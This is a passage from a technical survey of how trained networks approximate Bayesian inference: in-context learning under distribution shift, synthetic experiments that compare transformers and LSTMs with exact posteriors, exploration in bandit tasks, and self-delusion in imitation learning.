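If someone uses the network only on a type of task that made up one in a thousand training tasks, χ² + 1 is 1,000, and E has to be a thousand times smaller to keep the first term the same. For the 0.6 coin, χ² is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

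Within any fixed chi-squared distance, a large enough transformer with enough training data makes the first term negligible. Ma and colleagues then show that, for functions of smoothness β in d dimensions, the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−2β/(2β+d)). No method can achieve a faster rate, even if it is given the test distribution. The network does not need to be given β either, because the function's smoothness can be estimated from the examples. But larger shifts require a larger network and more training data, so no single network has this guarantee at every distance.

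Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, extend this kind of guarantee to confidence intervals for quantities such as average treatment effects. Their result holds for all but a vanishing share of the populations in the test distribution. Someone with one dataset to analyse would prefer a guarantee for one fixed population, but that requires a number of training samples exponential in the complexity of the prior, where a roughly quadratic number otherwise suffices. For a continuous prior, this is because any single population has probability zero, so a test distribution consisting of that population alone is infinitely far from the prior.

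### When the prompt does not look like training text

A task may be familiar to a language model even when the input is unusual. A few-shot prompt strings together unrelated examples, which ordinary documents seldom do. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, ask when a model trained on coherent documents can still infer the right task from such a prompt.

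They model text as a mixture of hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step, and each state emits tokens (pieces of text) with fixed probabilities. Each document has one latent "concept" θ, which sets the probabilities of moving between states throughout the document. A concept might be the format of a short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation.

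A prompt consists of n independent examples of k tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break, followed by a test input. The examples and the test input all come from the same concept θ*. In the paper's example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". A biography would be very unlikely to go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each new example adds misleading evidence as well as useful evidence.

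The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and compares the posterior weight of each rival concept θ with that of θ*. The rival's relative weight changes by a factor exp(n × rₙ), where rₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ tends to a negative number for every rival, only θ* survives. Xie and colleagues show that this happens under a distinguishability condition:

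KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim.

Each KL term on the left is the expected divergence between the prompt's distribution for one token of an example and the rival's prediction of it. On the right, ε_start bounds the error from starting each example afresh, and ε_delim bounds the error from concepts that treat the delimiter differently. For instance, if every token contributed 0.5 units of evidence and the two error bounds added up to 3, each example would need at least seven tokens. In this argument, adding examples would not make up for shorter ones, because the errors recur with every example.

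Under this condition, as n grows, the model's most probable answer comes to match that of the prompt distribution, and its error rate falls to the minimum. The theorem covers only the top answer, so the model's probabilities could still be inaccurate. When some rival concepts are too similar to θ* to meet the condition, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k under further assumptions, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also give similar answers.

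This result assumes that a single concept governs each document and that θ* is among the training concepts. It also assumes that any hidden state can follow any other under θ*, which ensures that no prompt is impossible. The result shows how in-context learning could arise from predicting coherent text, but not that internet text has this structure. It also describes the model as selecting a concept it already has, which is one of two possibilities the GPT-3 paper left open.

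Xie and colleagues tested the idea on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents (about 10 million tokens) generated from five concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. It did not rise when the training data came from a single concept or contained random transitions. The models also failed on prompts from five new concepts. Some failure of this kind is expected under exact Bayesian inference, because the closest of the five training concepts may be a poor substitute for a new one.

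The theory does not explain some results. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of length ten, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but in-context accuracies of 81.2% and 84.7%. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss, 1.35, reached 95.8%. One plausible explanation is that prompts are so rare under the training distribution that the loss hardly constrains what a network does with them. Reordering the same four examples changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. Exact Bayesian inference under this mixture can also depend on order, because it treats successive examples as connected text, so this sensitivity alone does not show that the transformer departs from it.

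### Inputs that training could not produce

If training can never produce an input, that input has zero probability and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. For example, a predictor trained only on two-headed and two-tailed coins has no posterior after it observes a head followed by a tail. Its forecast then depends on how the architecture and optimiser happened to shape its behaviour on such inputs.

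Müller and colleagues illustrate this with 100 small networks that all learned to label the input 0 as class 0 and the input 1 as class 1. Their predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely with the random seed. The researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, so that values in between could occur and the training distribution defined a correct prediction for them. The networks then agreed much more closely.

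A real network's predictions go wrong before the data's probability under its prior reaches zero. In another experiment, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on step functions, then gave it data that became steadily less likely under that prior. Its predictions stayed close to the exact posterior at first. As the data became less likely, it began to copy the value of the nearest example instead, even though the posterior was still well defined.

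## Experiments in which the correct Bayesian answer can be computed

For a few kinds of task, such as predicting flips of coins whose biases follow a known distribution, a formula gives the exact Bayesian forecast after any data. Researchers can train a network on samples from the prior without showing it the formula, and compare its forecasts with the exact ones. They usually draw a new task for each training sequence, from a set far too large for the network to memorise. If the network matches the formula on new sequences, it must have learned something about the whole family of tasks.

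This design can test whether a network acquires a known prior and uses it, even where the prior leads to bad forecasts, but not whether a model trained on natural data works the same way. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, point out that natural language has no true posterior to check against. Aswadi and colleagues note that even when a network's forecasts match the Bayesian ones, more than one prior could explain them.

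### Coins, dice and slot machines

Mikulik and colleagues ran the first systematic test, using ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all with episodes of 20 steps. The prediction tasks drew observations from coins, three-sided dice, exponential distributions or normal distributions. Some tasks differed only in the prior. For example, one coin task had uniformly distributed biases, and another had mostly coins that seldom land heads. In all ten prediction tasks, the exact Bayesian predictor needs only a few running totals.

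In a two-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average rewards. How much the player should explore depends on the prior. Mikulik and colleagues computed the optimal policy from Gittins indices, which rate each lever by its expected reward plus the value of the information gained by pulling it.

The researchers trained ten LSTM networks per task from different random starts. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then all converged on the Bayesian solution. Their final forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the networks trained on bandit problems earned almost the same reward as the optimal policy. The researchers compared rewards instead of individual choices because several bandit policies can be equally good. In these small problems, gradient descent found the predictor that the theorem describes.

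Similar outputs can come from different internal computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories, using the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Both the network and the Bayesian agent update their memory state with each observation. One agent simulates the other if a fixed function maps each of the other's states to one of its own, such that matched states produce the same outputs and lead to matched states after the same observation.

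They gave both agents the same observations, reduced the LSTM's state to its few main directions of variation, and trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's. On 500 new episodes, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the output changed when an agent continued from a translated state.

Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones worked well on both measures. When Bayesian states were translated into the network's, the states usually matched, but the outputs sometimes did not. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTM stores more information than the task requires. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian agent in the same state but may leave the LSTM in two different ones, and the counts of heads and tails don't determine which of the two is right. Their procedure may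 also contribute, because it sets the LSTM's minor directions to average values, which may create states that never occur in the network.

In the control experiment, networks with random weights often scored about as well on state similarity as trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to end up in a different memory state for each input history, so a translator can recover the head and tail counts from that state. Finding the Bayesian statistics in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that training put them there. The output comparison is stronger evidence, because an untrained network may hold the whole history but doesn't turn it into correct forecasts.

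They also replaced the LSTM with feedforward networks that saw only the last few observations. Short windows made performance much worse. Extending the window to the whole episode almost restored performance in some tasks, such as the dice task, but not in others.

### Functions and mixtures of functions

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer transformers to predict the values of unknown functions, which can have many unknown parameters, unlike a coin, which has one. Each prompt lists several inputs with the function's values, followed by a new input. Training penalised squared error, so the ideal output is the posterior mean of the function's value at the new input.

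In their clearest experiment, each function was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first weight was 3 for half of the functions and −3 for the other half, and the remaining weights came from a standard normal distribution. Suppose in the first example the first input is 1, the squares of the other inputs add to 9, and the output is 3. Bayes' rule gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, that the first weight is 3. The posterior mean of that weight is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3 = 2.28, a value that no training function has.

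Panwar and colleagues recovered the weights implied by the transformer's predictions by querying it at 20 inputs and solving the resulting equations. These weights were almost identical to the exact predictor's at every prompt length. They argue that this challenges a common two-stage account of in-context learning, in which a model first recognises the type of task and then solves it. The exact predictor instead averages over both types, updating the probability of each with every example. The result rules out a model that commits to one type early, since its predictions would differ from the average, but it doesn't rule out separate internal stages that pass on their uncertainty.

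The training data also determined which functions the transformers favoured when they had few examples. Panwar and colleagues built functions from waves of ten frequencies. When every training function could contain all ten frequencies, the transformer favoured none of them after two examples. In another experiment, each training function had a maximum frequency between 1 and 10, so the lowest frequency could appear in any function, but the highest only in functions with a maximum of 10. The transformer trained on these functions favoured low frequencies until it had enough examples to identify the right ones. Training data weighted towards high frequencies reversed this preference.

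They conclude that transformers add no inductive bias of their own. The results from their large models on these families are consistent with this, but some of the evidence is indirect. The exact answer for some families required too much computation, so they compared the transformers with sampling approximations or strong standard methods instead.

They also found departures from Bayesian prediction. One set of functions used products of two inputs. Ten inputs give 55 such products (including squares), and each family of functions used a particular ten of them, so there are about 29 billion possible families. Transformers trained on only ten families did poorly on new ones. As the number of training families rose towards 5,000, performance on new families improved and performance on familiar ones got worse, until the two were the same. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training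 families would have continued to do better on those than on new ones.

The outcome could also change during training. In noisy linear regression with between 128 and 2,048 fixed tasks, transformers first learned to handle new tasks as well as familiar ones, then lost part of that ability. A network trained on a limited set of tasks can reasonably be compared with two Bayesian predictors, one for the set and one for the wider family. These networks moved from the predictor for the family towards the predictor for the set.

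Transformers with only one or a few layers depart from Bayesian inference in a different way. Earlier studies found that they solve linear regression much as gradient descent would. Panwar and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that such small networks can carry out. The hypothesis fits the earlier finding that larger transformers come closer to the Bayesian answer.

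### Sources with shared structure

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) compare trained transformers with exact Bayesian predictors on sequences where evidence about one part helps to predict another. They also use the exact predictor to work out in advance how a transformer should behave under conditions absent from its training.

One small transformer learned from flips of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and another from flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases. Both then predicted the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 flips, the transformer with the two-coin prior lost 2.293 bits less than the other, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the two exact Bayesian predictors. The difference arises because a predictor with the two-coin prior only has to determine which of the two coins is being flipped, which adds at most 1 bit to its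 total loss. Estimating an arbitrary bias adds about 3 bits over the same flips.

The other sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A table holds these probabilities, with one row for each current token. Feder and Urbanke draw new tables for every sequence, so a transformer can learn only what the tables have in common:

- In the product source, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols follow independent chains. A predictor that knows the pairing has to learn two 8 × 8 tables with 112 free numbers, instead of a 64 × 64 table with 4,032.
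- In the hidden version, there are 16 tokens and the pairing changes with every sequence, so the predictor must also work out which pair each token stands for.
- In the shared-base source, every row is a distorted copy of one unknown distribution over 64 tokens. What follows one token is therefore evidence about what follows the others. A setting called depth controls the distortion, and at depth 0 all the rows are identical. A control version uses a uniform base distribution, which leaves nothing to infer about the base.
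- In the pooled source, each sequence comes from one of three families (product, shared-base or uniform-base), and nothing tells the predictor which.

When the tokens made the structure visible, two layers were enough to come close to the exact predictor. Hidden structure needed a larger network and more training. The table shows the regret per token on the hidden product source after 1,024 tokens, for two training runs of each design:

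| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| Transformer, 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The exact predictor's regret is 0.038 bits. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing has a regret of 0.124 bits, so the two-layer transformers gained almost nothing from the hidden structure, even with four times as much training. Two runs of the same four-layer design ended with very different regrets. The eight-layer models also used a different learning-rate schedule, so the table doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth.

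There are 259,459,200 possible pairings, and the exact predictor averages over all of them. By the bound on rare tasks, not knowing the pairing adds at most log₂ of that number to its loss, just under 28 bits over a whole sequence. The actual increase was 27.5 bits. The eight-layer transformers lost only 8 to 10 bits more than the exact predictor over 1,024 predictions, although no network of that size could go through every pairing. Most of this extra loss came in the middle of the sequence. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the averaging is hardest to imitate there, because the evidence has ruled out many pairings but more than one is still plausible.

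Model size had a similar effect on the shared-base source. After 64 tokens, two-layer models had a loss up to 0.22 bits per token higher than the exact predictor's, while the difference for eight-layer models was less than 0.007. On the pooled source, the gap after four tokens fell from about 0.02 bits with two layers to 0.005 in one run and 0.003 in the other with four layers. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on problems in which the prior is itself unknown came similarly close to the exact answer, a hierarchical Bayes estimator.

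### Predicting a network's mistakes

A transformer that matches the exact predictor on familiar tasks might still behave differently elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke therefore scrambled the 64 labels of the product source and tested a two-layer transformer trained on the original labels. It had no way of knowing about the change, and under the old pairing the two symbols no longer follow independent chains. However long the sequence, a predictor that assumes independent chains keeps an average extra loss per token of

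H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

Here U and V are the two symbols of the current label, U′ and V′ are those of the next, and H is the average uncertainty in bits. The first two terms give the uncertainty when each symbol is predicted from its own predecessor alone. The third gives the smaller uncertainty when both symbols are predicted from both predecessors.

In the harder of two settings, this formula gives a regret of 2.237 bits. The transformer's measured regret after 1,024 tokens was 2.309 bits. Most of the difference comes from the finite length of the sequence, since the exact predictor's regret was still 2.299 bits. These regrets are large, given that ignoring the data and guessing uniformly would produce a regret of 2.89 bits. The transformer had acquired the prior's false assumption along with its useful ones. The match was less close after 32 tokens, when the transformer's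 regret was 0.209 bits higher than the exact predictor's. Four-layer models reduced that gap to about 0.06 bits.

In another test, one or both of the symbols began to follow a new table after 256 tokens, with no signal to the predictor. If a predictor treats the two symbols separately, their regrets add up, so two changes should raise the total regret twice as much as one. One change raised the transformer's regret after 1,024 tokens by 0.173 bits. The predicted increase for two changes was therefore 0.345 bits (doubled before rounding), and the measured increase was 0.350.

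The doubling is a narrow test because the prediction of 0.345 comes from the transformer's own figure for one change. Any predictor that treats the two symbols separately and in the same way would pass, whatever its prior. The total regret is better evidence about the prior. With two changes, it was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the exact predictor.

Two further tests used the shared-base family. In the first, the current token had never appeared before, so there was no direct evidence about what follows it. At depth 1, after 64 tokens, the exact predictor still did 0.799 bits better than a uniform guess by using what had followed other tokens. The transformer did 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess. In the control source, where what follows other tokens gives no information about what follows the current one, the transformer's forecast was almost exactly uniform.

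The second concerned copying, or raising the probability of whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Copying can't help at depth 0, where the order of the tokens carries no information. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on ordinary sequences and another on the same sequences with the tokens shuffled, so that the other could learn only from frequencies. At depth 0, the transformer trained on ordinary sequences did slightly worse. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, it used 0.263 fewer bits per token than the other, compared with a difference of 0.262 bits between the corresponding exact predictors.

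The transformer and the exact predictor disagreed on some coins outside the prior. Feder and Urbanke tested the two-coin transformer on a coin with a bias of 0.4, the mirror image of the earlier 0.6 coin. The exact predictor again loses 0.151 bits per flip, but after 256 flips the transformer lost only 0.130. Such a coin gives about 102 heads in 256 flips, at least eight standard deviations from the average for either training coin, so training had almost no influence on the transformer's forecast. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through, the transformer's regret was at one point 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's but ended higher. The transformer trained on uniformly distributed biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its exact counterpart on all these sequences.

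The scrambled labels were also outside the prior but caused no such breakdown. A likely reason is that each symbol of a scrambled label, taken by itself, still produces counts of a kind that training covered. If the network processes the two symbols separately, little in its input differs from what it received in training.

All these sources are synthetic, with at most 64 tokens, and the largest network had 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke also caution that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior. They expect the correspondence to fail when training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because then no exact predictor of this kind exists to imitate.

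### When a larger network does not help

Architecture can matter more than size. Agarwal and colleagues trained several kinds of network on tasks with known answers and measured how far the entropy (uncertainty) of each forecast was from the correct value. In one task, the network had to learn a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, where the exact predictor only has to rule out outputs that have already appeared. A transformer, an LSTM and Mamba (a recurrent design whose memory updates depend on the input) came within about 0.01 bits of the correct entropy, while a feedforward network was off by 1.85 bits.

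A second task required the network to track the hidden state of a hidden Markov model whose probabilities were given at the start of the sequence. The average error was 0.02 bits for Mamba and 0.05 for the transformer, but 0.41 for the LSTM, which had the most weights of the three. This fits the good results that Mikulik and colleagues had with LSTMs, since their prediction tasks needed only running totals. An LSTM might do better with a different training procedure, since Agarwal and colleagues used only one.

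How closely a transformer matched the exact answer also depended on sequence length. A transformer tuned for the hidden-state task had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. On sequences of 50, its error was 0.029 bits, which is still small but almost 400 times as large.

In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) found a case where more capacity hardly helped. Each function mapped 16 symbols one-to-one onto the same 16 symbols. Half of the functions were rotations, which add the same number to every symbol and wrap round at 16, and the rest were arbitrary one-to-one mappings. The first input-output pair is equally likely under both kinds, so it leaves the probability of a rotation at 50%. A second pair that fits a rotation is 15 times as likely under a rotation as under an arbitrary mapping, so the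 probability of a rotation rises to 94%. A third pair that also fits raises it to 99.5%.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the exact entropy when the symbols were ordinary number tokens. Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new random names in every sequence, with a header that listed their order. The exact predictor becomes certain as quickly as before, but the transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits. A model 112 times as large still had an error of 1.17 bits. The error was only 0.009 bits when the random names stayed the same in every sequence.

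A transformer trained only to read the header reached 100% accuracy, so reading it was not the obstacle. A transformer that had to read the header and then add was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In the hidden product source of Feder and Urbanke, the meaning of the labels also changed with every sequence, yet eight layers were enough. One difference is that their transformer could learn the pairing by comparing how the labels behave, without doing arithmetic on them. Dalal and colleagues got a similar result with mappings that swap the symbols in pairs, which a network can recognise by checking whether applying the mapping to an output returns the input. The small transformer came within 0.009 bits of the exact answer on these mappings, even with new names in every sequence.

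## How the task distribution sets an agent's exploration

Unlike a forecaster's predictions of coin flips, an agent's choices partly determine what it observes. For example, an agent choosing between slot machines learns about a machine's payout rate only by playing it. The agent therefore needs a prior to judge whether new evidence is worth gathering, as well as to interpret the evidence it has.

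### What a pull is worth

Suppose a player has two pulls left and two slot machines to choose from. The player knows that one machine pays 1 unit with probability 0.55, but doesn't know the other machine's rate. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the unknown machine pays 0.50 units on average, so a player with only one pull left should choose the known machine.

With two pulls left, it is better to try the unknown machine first. Half the time it pays out, which raises its expected rate to 2/3, and the player stays with it. Otherwise its expected rate falls to 1/3, and the player switches to the known machine. The expected total is

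0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108,

compared with 1.100 for pulling the known machine twice. Trying the unknown machine costs 0.05 on the first pull, but the value of the information is 0.058 on the second.

Now suppose the unknown rate has a Beta(10,10) prior, which is what a uniform prior becomes after nine wins and nine losses. The average rate is still 0.50, but a win raises it only to 11/21, or 0.524. The player will return to the known machine whether the first pull wins or loses, so the information is worth nothing, and trying the unknown machine first earns 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05. The player should no longer explore, even though only the prior has changed and the rewards and number of pulls are the same as before.

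An agent that trains on many such machines can learn this without any bonus for exploring. The training objective is the total reward, averaged over machines. If the agent has a memory, its second choice can depend on the first result, so the first pull gets credit for the later reward it makes possible. But the incentive can be weak. It would take tens of thousands of episodes to reliably distinguish the difference between 1.108 and 1.100 from chance.

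*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested what this kind of exploration requires by fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion parameters to estimate the value of each arm in three-armed bandits. The payout rates stayed the same for n rounds on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an oracle scores 1, the agent scored 0.704 with n = 30, 0.325 with n = 3 and 0.043 with n = 1. With n = 30 but room for only 32 tokens of history, it scored −0.052.

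With n = 1, nothing the agent learns can help it later, so the fall in score does not by itself show that it explored less. Another result complicates the explanation. When training counted only the immediate reward, the agent still varied its choices early on and did about as well on the bandits. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that its value estimates varied enough to act like random sampling. In a gridworld, where reaching a goal takes many steps, the same change lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408.

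### Two training templates

Ortega and colleagues give one training template for agents that use Thompson sampling and another for Bayes-optimal agents. A Thompson sampler draws a task at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that task. A Bayes-optimal agent takes the action with the highest expected total reward, including the reward that new information makes possible.

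To train a Thompson sampler, the designer needs an expert who knows the true task. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its action from these probabilities. The expert supplies the action it would have taken, and the network is scored by log loss on that action. By the same argument as for forecasts, the ideal network outputs the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the posterior on tasks. If the expert always chooses the best arm, the network's probability for each arm is the posterior probability that the arm is best.

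The Bayes-optimal template replaces the expert with a reward function. For each action, the network estimates the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the network's estimate for the next step. The agent acts almost at random early in training, then increasingly favours the actions with the highest estimates. Ortega and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal policy much harder to learn than Thompson sampling, because it requires solving an equation that links each action's value to those of later actions.

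In the slot-machine example, the Bayes-optimal agent always tries the unknown machine first under the uniform prior and never tries it under Beta(10,10). A Thompson sampler tries it first with a probability of 45% under the uniform prior and about 33% under Beta(10,10), which are the probabilities that the machine's rate exceeds 0.55. A Thompson sampler also ignores how many pulls remain, so it may explore on the last one, when information is useless. Under the uniform prior it earns 1.074 on average over the two pulls, less than a player who never explores.

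Thompson sampling can also miss information that is worth more than the reward given up to get it. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used an "oracle bandit" with eleven arms. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm gives 5. An expert who knows the answer never pulls the eleventh arm, so a Thompson sampler never does either. It tries the other arms one by one and misses 4.5 times on average, which loses 18 units of reward. Pulling the eleventh arm first loses about 4.5 units.

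### A transformer that predicts the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the best action in a task from a dataset of past actions and rewards in that task. In the paper's bandit experiments, each task had five arms with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The training datasets came from randomly generated mixtures of actions, so they contained no examples of deliberate exploration.

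At test time, the DPT started with an empty dataset, sampled actions from its own predictions and added each result to the dataset. Its regret (here, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm) matched that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms with uncertain payouts. Lee and colleagues proved that an ideal DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, with the training distribution as its prior. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the implied steps as forming a posterior over tasks, sampling a task from it and following the best policy for that task.

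The theorem assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly and that whoever collected the datasets chose actions using only the observed history. Under these conditions, the ideal DPT does not depend on which algorithm collected the data, as long as the algorithms could produce the same datasets. In an experiment that supports this, a hidden linear rule connected the arms' rewards in each task, but the algorithm that collected the training data ignored the rule. The DPT learned to use the rule from the task distribution and did nearly as well as an algorithm that had the arms' features in advance.

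Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether trained DPTs satisfy the theorem's conclusion. In a simple bandit, a posterior sampler's choice depends only on how often it has pulled each arm and the total reward from each. The researchers sorted datasets by reward, or replaced individual rewards while keeping each arm's average the same. These changes should not affect a posterior sampler, but they systematically shifted the DPT's action probabilities in every setting tested. A version of the network that could not detect order still failed when individual rewards were replaced.

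They also tested the martingale property, which requires that a model's action probabilities do not drift on average as it conditions on its own simulated future. The test needs a model that also predicts rewards, so they trained two variants. DPT′ learned to predict the best arm and that arm's reward. Its simulated rewards are therefore likely to be too high for an arm that may not be the best, and even an exact Bayesian version could drift. GDPT learned to predict the next action and reward in Thompson-sampling records, so it gives a fairer test. GDPT failed all but two of its martingale tests, although its regret closely tracked Thompson sampling's in bandits with normally distributed rewards.

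Good rewards are therefore weak evidence that an agent samples exactly from the posterior. The tests show that the departures are systematic, but they don't show that the departures are large, because even a small shift is detectable with 5,000 samples per test. Datasets sorted by reward are also extremely rare in training, so errors on them barely affect the loss.

### Agents that learn from reward

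Mikulik and colleagues' recurrent networks came close to the Bayes-optimal reward on simple bandits. Kuo and colleagues found the same on two-armed bandits, including some whose payout rates changed over time. On the oracle bandit, however, a network trained only on reward performed below the optimum. It learned to pull the oracle arm first but did not consistently use the information it gave.

They then trained a second network of the same size to predict upcoming observations and rewards, with a separate part that learned to choose actions. This network learned the optimal policy. The task distribution made the oracle's answer worth obtaining in both cases, but learning from reward alone was not enough to use it well. Prediction gives the network a detailed error signal about what its observations mean, rather than only the score for its actions that reward provides.

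Exploration also depends on when the reward arrives. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) trained transformers to identify a hidden target. Before answering, an agent could take noisy readings from several tools, at a penalty, and the problem was small enough to compute the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. Out of four candidate policies, transformers rewarded only for the final result made choices closest to the Bayes-optimal one. Those rewarded for immediate progress at each step were closest to a short-sighted policy that considers the value of only one more reading.

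Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit an action received for later progress. As the weight on later progress rose from 0 to 1, the agents moved from the short-sighted policy to the Bayes-optimal one, crossing over between 0.5 and 0.7. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between final and immediate rewards when it read the tool descriptions as text. The tasks were the same throughout, so even a designer who controls the task distribution will get an agent that explores short-sightedly if the reward is short-sighted.

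Larger language models can also learn to explore too little. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit episodes of 50 pulls and tested them on 300. One 7-billion-parameter model received a reward whenever its choice matched UCB's. Over 300 pulls it chose the best arm 85.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for UCB and 78.5% for Thompson sampling. But in 7.8% of episodes it never chose the best arm again after the 50th pull, compared with 3.1% for UCB and none for Thompson sampling. (There were only 64 episodes, so these are five episodes and two.)

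The model's written reasoning helps explain this. UCB adds a bonus to each arm that grows slowly while the arm goes unused, so it eventually tries every arm again. The model had learned a similar formula, but its bonus depends only on the arm's own pulls, so the model may never return to an unlucky arm. This behaviour differs from UCB but may still be Bayes-optimal. Over 50 pulls, an optimal agent may also give up on the best arm, just as the player with the Beta(10,10) prior never tries the unknown machine. A fairer comparison would use the optimal policy for the training distribution and its 50-pull horizon.

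### When an imitator treats its own actions as evidence

Lee and colleagues also trained a DPT on datasets that contained extra examples of the best action. Whoever adds such examples must already know the task, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. How often an action appears is then evidence that it is good, so the model learned to favour frequent actions. This is reasonable when an expert chose the actions, but not when the model chose them itself.

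Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting error self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is one half.

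More experience does not necessarily correct the error. They also built a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds on arm 3 against any other arm by six, while the failure divides them by three. Its belief that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. It should count only the failure, which would lower its belief to 1/13, or about 8%. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls each, an imitator that made this error settled on a wrong arm.

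The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as causal interventions. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) means that the agent set the action itself, which cuts the link between the action and whatever the expert would have known. The posterior after action a and observation o is then

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a in task θ. Without that factor, the agent learns only from the effects of its actions. If it then samples its next action from the corrected forecast of the expert's action, it is using Thompson sampling. In the three sample runs with this correction, the imitator tried several arms and then mostly pulled the best one.

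A network can learn the correction if its training follows the Thompson-sampling template. The agent takes the action it chose, the expert then shows what it would have done, and the loss applies to the expert's action. Because the agent chose without knowing the task, its past actions carry no hidden information about the task, and the network learns not to treat them as evidence. The original DPT avoided the problem in a similar way, since the actions in its training datasets did not depend on the task.

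Recorded demonstrations alone are generally not enough. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording with the right action doesn't help, because it may come from a different task. A larger dataset doesn't help either, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced every action in it. *Shaking the foundations* therefore concludes that the learner needs assumptions about what the expert knew. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) still treats this as a central difficulty, because anything the expert can see and the imitator cannot may become a hidden common cause of actions and outcomes.

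*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives an everyday driving example of the error. The expert brakes for a hazard on the road, which turns on a brake light on the dashboard. An imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake because the light is on. The error matters less when the observations reveal what the expert knew, for instance if the hazard is clearly visible.

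Conditioning a predictive model on high reward does not avoid the problem. The model can then select actions as if it were in a task where its choice happens to succeed, even though picking a box cannot put the prize there. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a separate failure when most of the training data come from poor decision-makers. The model may correctly predict that an action usually ends badly for them and so avoid it, even when it would be the right choice for an agent that acts well afterwards.

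## Which prior a model acquires from a limited set of tasks

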